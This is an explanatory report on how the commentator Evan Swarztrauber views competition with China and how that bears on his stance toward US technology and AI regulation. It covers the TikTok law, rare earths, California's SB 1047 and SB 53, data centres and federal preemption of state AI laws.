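Apps don't need FCC authorisation, so the government needed another way to deal with TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In April 2024 President Biden signed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or see it banned. Swarztrauber moderated a debate on the law that week. Michael Sobolik, then at the American Foreign Policy Council, and the antitrust writer Matt Stoller supported a forced sale. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Mike Godwin, a lawyer who had worked for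 TikTok, opposed it.

Supporters of the law compared it to long-standing limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters, according to the episode notes. They feared that Beijing could use an app with 170 million American users for surveillance and propaganda. Opponents raised the First Amendment and warned that the government might go after X or Truth Social next. The dispute over routers raises no real speech objection, so someone could consistently support one ban and oppose the other. The notes don't include Swarztrauber's own opinion, which he was expected to keep out of the debate as its moderator.

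The Supreme Court later upheld the law unanimously, but CNAS (2025) warned that the emerging deal would let ByteDance keep a significant stake and would apparently leave China in control of the algorithm.

Sobolik returned soon afterwards for an episode called "How to Win the New Cold War". The Foundation for American Innovation's one-sentence description says they discussed the conflict and how America could "turn the tide". The repeat invitation shows that Swarztrauber thought Sobolik worth hearing again, but not that he accepts the Cold War comparison. In the Carr interview, Swarztrauber used the phrase "great power competition".

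### Rare earths

The United States needs rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China can withhold them much as Washington can withhold chips. In October 2025 China added five of these metals to its export control list, though it soon offered a one-year reprieve. Swarztrauber discussed the problem that December with Farrell Gregory of FAI and Joseph Krause, whose company, Radical AI, uses AI to search for new materials.

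China controls 60 percent of the world's production of critical minerals and more than 80 percent of refining capacity, according to unsigned notes from the Foundation for American Innovation. These figures cover rare earths and other minerals such as cobalt. The refining share matters more in a crisis, because a new mine elsewhere is little help if its ore still has to be refined in China. According to the same notes, 70 percent of cobalt reserves are in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where China owns about 70 percent of cobalt production.

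Building AI data centres has "only spiked demand further", according to the same notes. Hard drives and cooling fans, for instance, contain rare-earth magnets. The notes don't include data centres' share of the demand, and they also list electric vehicles and fighter jets among the users.

Krause wanted to design alloys that avoid Chinese-controlled materials and to shorten the process, which usually takes 10 to 20 years and costs over $100 million. Gregory saw no single solution for the 60 minerals on the government's critical list, whose markets range from $8 billion for rare earths to $250 billion for copper. The Trump administration had taken a $400 million stake in the mining company MP Materials, far smaller than its stake in Intel, and committed $2 billion to stockpiles. The notes describe these measures as aggressive but do not record whether Swarztrauber approved of them.

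### Markets and industrial policy

Near the end of the Carr interview, Swarztrauber discussed what such measures mean for Republicans, who had long wanted the FCC to cut rules and leave markets alone. Besides banning devices, Carr had secured protections for workers as a condition of approving telecom mergers. Swarztrauber said supporters saw this as a correction to "free market absolutism", while critics saw it as coercion. He called it "a real shift" but didn't say whether he welcomed it. Carr replied that he had also removed about 130,000 words of regulation, and that Trump wanted the best deal for the country in each case.

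Swarztrauber opposed abolishing the FCC, asking who would then "manage the interference" between radio signals. Many free-market conservatives would accept that modest defence of regulation. His description of the FCC's drone work as "effectively industrial policy" is more revealing, because he used the term without complaint just after describing China's cheap exports. In his earlier trade testimony he went further, asking for tariffs and preferential government purchasing. He evidently accepts intervention when he thinks a foreign government has already distorted the market.

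Swarztrauber's questions don't clearly show how far he would take this policy. Within a few minutes he asked about banning routers that nobody makes in the US, as a critic might, and about binding promises to build in America, as a supporter might. He also told Carr, his former boss, "I know you're not trying to pick winners and losers", conceding a point that a tougher interviewer might have pressed.

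In July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made power inverters, which convert current from solar panels for use on the grid, to its list of equipment considered a national security risk. Three weeks later the Department of War decided that inverters eligible for a domestic manufacturing tax credit posed no such risk and should not count as foreign-made.

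## How competition with China bears on his view of domestic AI rules

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, called competition with China "the refrain constantly invoked by opponents of AI regulation". Swarztrauber has mocked arguments of this kind, though he acknowledges that they are sometimes right. As with export controls, he has published too few statements to show which AI laws he opposes, which he accepts, or how much competition with China influences his position.

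### The "China wins" remark

His most relevant statement is in the introduction to The Center Edge, released in May 2026, where he listed arguments he considers typical of Washington. One was that the internet would die if the FCC repealed net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic alike. His "favorite" was that unless Washington does exactly what the speaker wants, "China wins and America loses." He said such arguments are "not always wrong" and that sometimes "the edge case is the whole point", but he called them "almost always exaggerated" and added that "that exaggeration is political."

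Swarztrauber objects to exaggerated claims that a law would make the United States lose the AI race. His objection leaves room for a smaller and better supported claim, such as that the law would delay American developers by a week. It also applies to both sides, because he said "does or does not". It covers people who predict a Chinese victory unless Congress bans chip sales as well as those who predict one if California regulates AI. He presumably did not mean to dismiss every warning about China, since his own trade testimony warned that the United States could come to depend on Chinese wafers.

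Swarztrauber gave no AI example of an edge case that is "the whole point", but laws on catastrophic risk fit the description. Legislators write them for disasters that may never happen, so calling the disaster unlikely is not enough to show that the law is bad.

Two other pieces of evidence, neither about AI, suggest that he does not oppose technology regulation as such. In the same introduction, he listed as an exaggeration the claim that age verification is a first step to "authoritarian digital ID", and a year earlier he had written a paper for FAI on how websites might check ages while protecting privacy, so he probably accepts some age checks. In The Daily Signal, he and Luke Hogg wrote that the federal government was serving "massive software companies" rather than taxpayers, which suggests that he does not simply side with the industry.

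### California's two bills

Swarztrauber took up AI regulation in May 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. According to The Dynamist's *California Comes for AI w/ Brian Chau & Dean Ball* (2024), the bill would have created a new regulatory division and required developers to show that their technology would not be used for harm such as building a bioweapon. Both guests were critics of the bill, and the episode notes referred listeners to an article by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz for the other side.

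Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Four days after the veto, Ball returned to The Dynamist with FAI's Sam Hammond. The notes for that episode, *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond* (2024), describe the fight largely as a contest for influence involving Nancy Pelosi, Elon Musk, Google and OpenAI.

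A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. Besides its publication and reporting duties, the law requires developers to maintain protocols against misuse and to protect employees who report serious risks, according to a summary by the Foundation for American Innovation. The summary introduced Swarztrauber's October 2025 interview with Perault and Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

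Their proposal to regulate only misuse would have a state pursue a person who used a model to commit a crime such as fraud, but place no special duties on the company that trained it. They also argued that exempting models below a certain training cost or amount of computing power would not reliably spare start-ups, because these are the wrong measures. The proposal avoids burdening developers who have harmed nobody, but it works badly for the disasters that worried Wiener, since punishing someone after a biological attack does little for the victims, and only the developer may have known beforehand what the model could do. The firm also has a financial stake because it invests in AI start-ups.

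China does not appear in the notes for these three episodes. The notes describe the dispute as one about safety, open-source software and the burden on small companies. The guests may well have discussed China on air, but whoever wrote the notes did not think it central.

### Testing the argument on SB 53

The argument from competition against an AI rule has four steps: the rule raises developers' costs, the costs slow them down, the delay helps China, and that loss outweighs the rule's benefits. If each step had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 24 percent chance of being true. Going straight from "this rule costs money" to "China wins" ignores most of that uncertainty and is one way to arrive at the exaggeration Swarztrauber described.

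Complying with SB 53 costs money, because companies have to write and update documents, set up a reporting channel and pay lawyers. As enacted, though, the duty to publish a safety framework applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of revenue at that threshold. The notes for the a16z interview include no estimate of compliance costs. As a rough illustration, twenty full-time staff at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, which is 1.2 percent of revenue at the threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

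The stronger argument about costs concerns the burden of complying with many state laws at once. a16z's *Preemption, Explained* argues that start-ups lack the money and legal teams to follow different, and possibly conflicting, requirements in Texas, California, Florida and New York. Larger rivals can absorb the expense. This is a plausible objection to fifty separate sets of state rules, but it is mainly about small American companies losing ground to big ones. SB 53 also puts its heaviest duties on the big companies.

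Costs of this kind slow development only if engineers have to wait for the paperwork or the company cuts research to pay for it. SB 53 does not require developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model. It took effect in January 2026, and by July Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed software vulnerabilities that Torres (2026) described as "buried for decades" in *Breakthrough Models and New Cyber Threats (with Evan Swarztrauber)*. Progress might have been faster without the law, but there is no sign of a crippling delay.

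A mandatory waiting period would slow AI development more. In 2026, President Trump was due to sign an order creating a voluntary programme for government testing of powerful models before release, but he cancelled the signing hours beforehand. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The order he issued two weeks later cut the testing period from ninety days to thirty, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Because the programme was voluntary, a company that feared losing ninety days could have declined to take part.

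Whether a delay would help China depends on what Chinese developers do with the time. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, called the belief that China would keep going and win if America slowed down "complete BS". His dismissal is too sweeping, since a California law would give a Chinese company no obvious reason to pause. But Beijing imposes its own requirements on AI services, Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and those who train on the outputs of American models would have to wait longer for a better model to copy.

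The argument is strongest for abilities where being first matters in itself. If an American model could find a flaw in widely used software a month before a Chinese model did, defenders would have a month to repair it. A rule that delayed the American model by a month would do damage even if the United States kept its overall lead. SB 53's reporting duties seem unlikely to cause that long a delay.

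The law may also help American security. A state that hears early about a dangerous incident can warn others, and a whistleblower may reveal that a company is ignoring a risk. The law also requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, which matters a good deal if China is the competitor. Swarztrauber returned to this kind of problem in July 2026, in a joint episode with Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute. According to Torres, one listed question was whether policymakers could get companies to share information about threats while holding them accountable for insecure systems, but the description doesn't include his answer.

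Applied to SB 53, the claim that regulation helps China is weak at every step after the first. This judgement covers only one fairly light law. SB 1047 would have required much more of developers, and requirements from many states could add up to a burden that no single state intended.

### Data centres

The China argument is harder to doubt when it is applied to local decisions about data centres. Filing a report late doesn't reduce a developer's compute, but being unable to build or power a data centre does, and compute is the advantage that export controls are meant to preserve.

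Swarztrauber discussed the subject on November 17, 2025 with Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, and Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). FAI's unsigned notes cite an estimate of more than $1 trillion in data-centre spending over four years. Residents get construction jobs and tax revenue but complain about noise, water use and electricity bills. One question in the notes is whether officials can balance "legitimate local concerns" without "hamstringing a strategic imperative".

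Whoever wrote that question accepted that the residents had a point and that the country needed the data centres. The question does not name China, but it is closer to the China argument than anything in the notes on California's bills. If one town refuses a data centre, the project may only move to another county, but refusals across the country would limit what American companies can build. The national interest is therefore a better argument for expanding the power grid, or paying communities more to host data centres, than for telling a particular town that its objections help Beijing.

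### Conservatives on both sides

Some conservatives were suspicious of this argument before ChatGPT existed, when large technology companies were warning that stronger antitrust law would weaken America against China. Ellis and Frederick (2022), in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the warning self-serving. They wrote that Google, Apple and Amazon were not "national champions" like China's state-sponsored companies and were entangled with the Chinese Communist Party. They argued that new competitors would do more for national security than protecting the existing giants would.

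Heritage's argument was about antitrust and applies only partly to AI rules. If American strength comes from new entrants, a rule that falls on the largest companies does little harm, while one that start-ups cannot afford to follow does a lot. That reasoning would support both SB 53's revenue threshold and a16z's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. A defender of the big companies could reply that few newcomers have the money and hardware now needed to train the most advanced models, so slowing the leaders slows the country.

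Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) makes a broader criticism from outside the conservative movement. It describes the industry's case against regulation as "a handy argument" that companies also hope will win them federal bailouts and energy subsidies. A self-interested argument can still be correct, but a motive to overstate the danger is a good reason to ask for evidence. Swarztrauber makes a similar point when he calls the exaggeration "political."

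In defense of a single national approach, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress to adopt a clear framework so that the country would be "prepared to win the computational revolution" (Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*). One set of rules would be easier to follow than fifty, even if the federal rules were strict. This supports consistent rules, but it doesn't justify removing state laws before Congress has written a replacement.

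A week after publishing his remark about China, Swarztrauber interviewed two conservatives who worried that government would have too little power to regulate AI. John Ehrett, former chief counsel to Senator Josh Hawley, and Brad Littlejohn of American Compass had written about lawsuits by families who blamed chatbots for the suicides of young users. AI companies responded that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. If courts accept this defence, it could block both state and federal rules. Ehrett and Littlejohn argued that AI may require "a serious course correction" in free speech law, according to The Center Edge. Its notes on the interview describe the questions as uncomfortable and don't mention China.

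### Where federal preemption stands

Before the moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, its supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five, added exceptions and tied it to new federal broadband money, according to LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI). The Senate still voted 99–1 to remove it. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn led the effort to kill the original proposal, according to Schneier on Security. Eight days after the vote, Swarztrauber released "A Post-Mortem on a Moratorium" with James Wallner and Luke Hogg of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). In its one-sentence description, FAI says only that the guests would "break down the collapse".

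The original text would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that universal preemption was "likely unnecessary for now". It suggested that Congress start with national security risks and perhaps transparency, though it saw value in letting states experiment with transparency rules first. Under that approach, the federal government would handle the risks most related to China, while California would keep its publication requirements, at least for a time.

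Trump revived preemption that November, calling for one federal standard so that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America", as Reason (2025) reported. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put it in the annual defence bill. Opponents included Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. Swarztrauber interviewed Ball about the plan on November 24. According to notes from the Foundation for American Innovation, supporters were now promising federal safeguards on AI safety and child protection to win over sceptics. Congress left the measure out of the defence bill.

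On December 11 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, but the federal government can challenge it in court or withhold federal money, and a leaked draft had proposed both. The order also committed the administration to recommending preemption legislation to Congress, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*. The White House delivered its recommendation on March 20, 2026, in a four-page document that Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* described as "thin on details". The document asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" but did not specify which laws those are.

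In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a nationwide framework. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan bargain even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Jung works at TechFreedom, Swarztrauber's former employer. Swarztrauber had said much the same a month earlier in the introduction to The Center Edge. He listed AI first among the issues that Washington settles only when "enough people in the middle of the room" agree on something specific, but he did not say what the agreement on AI should contain.
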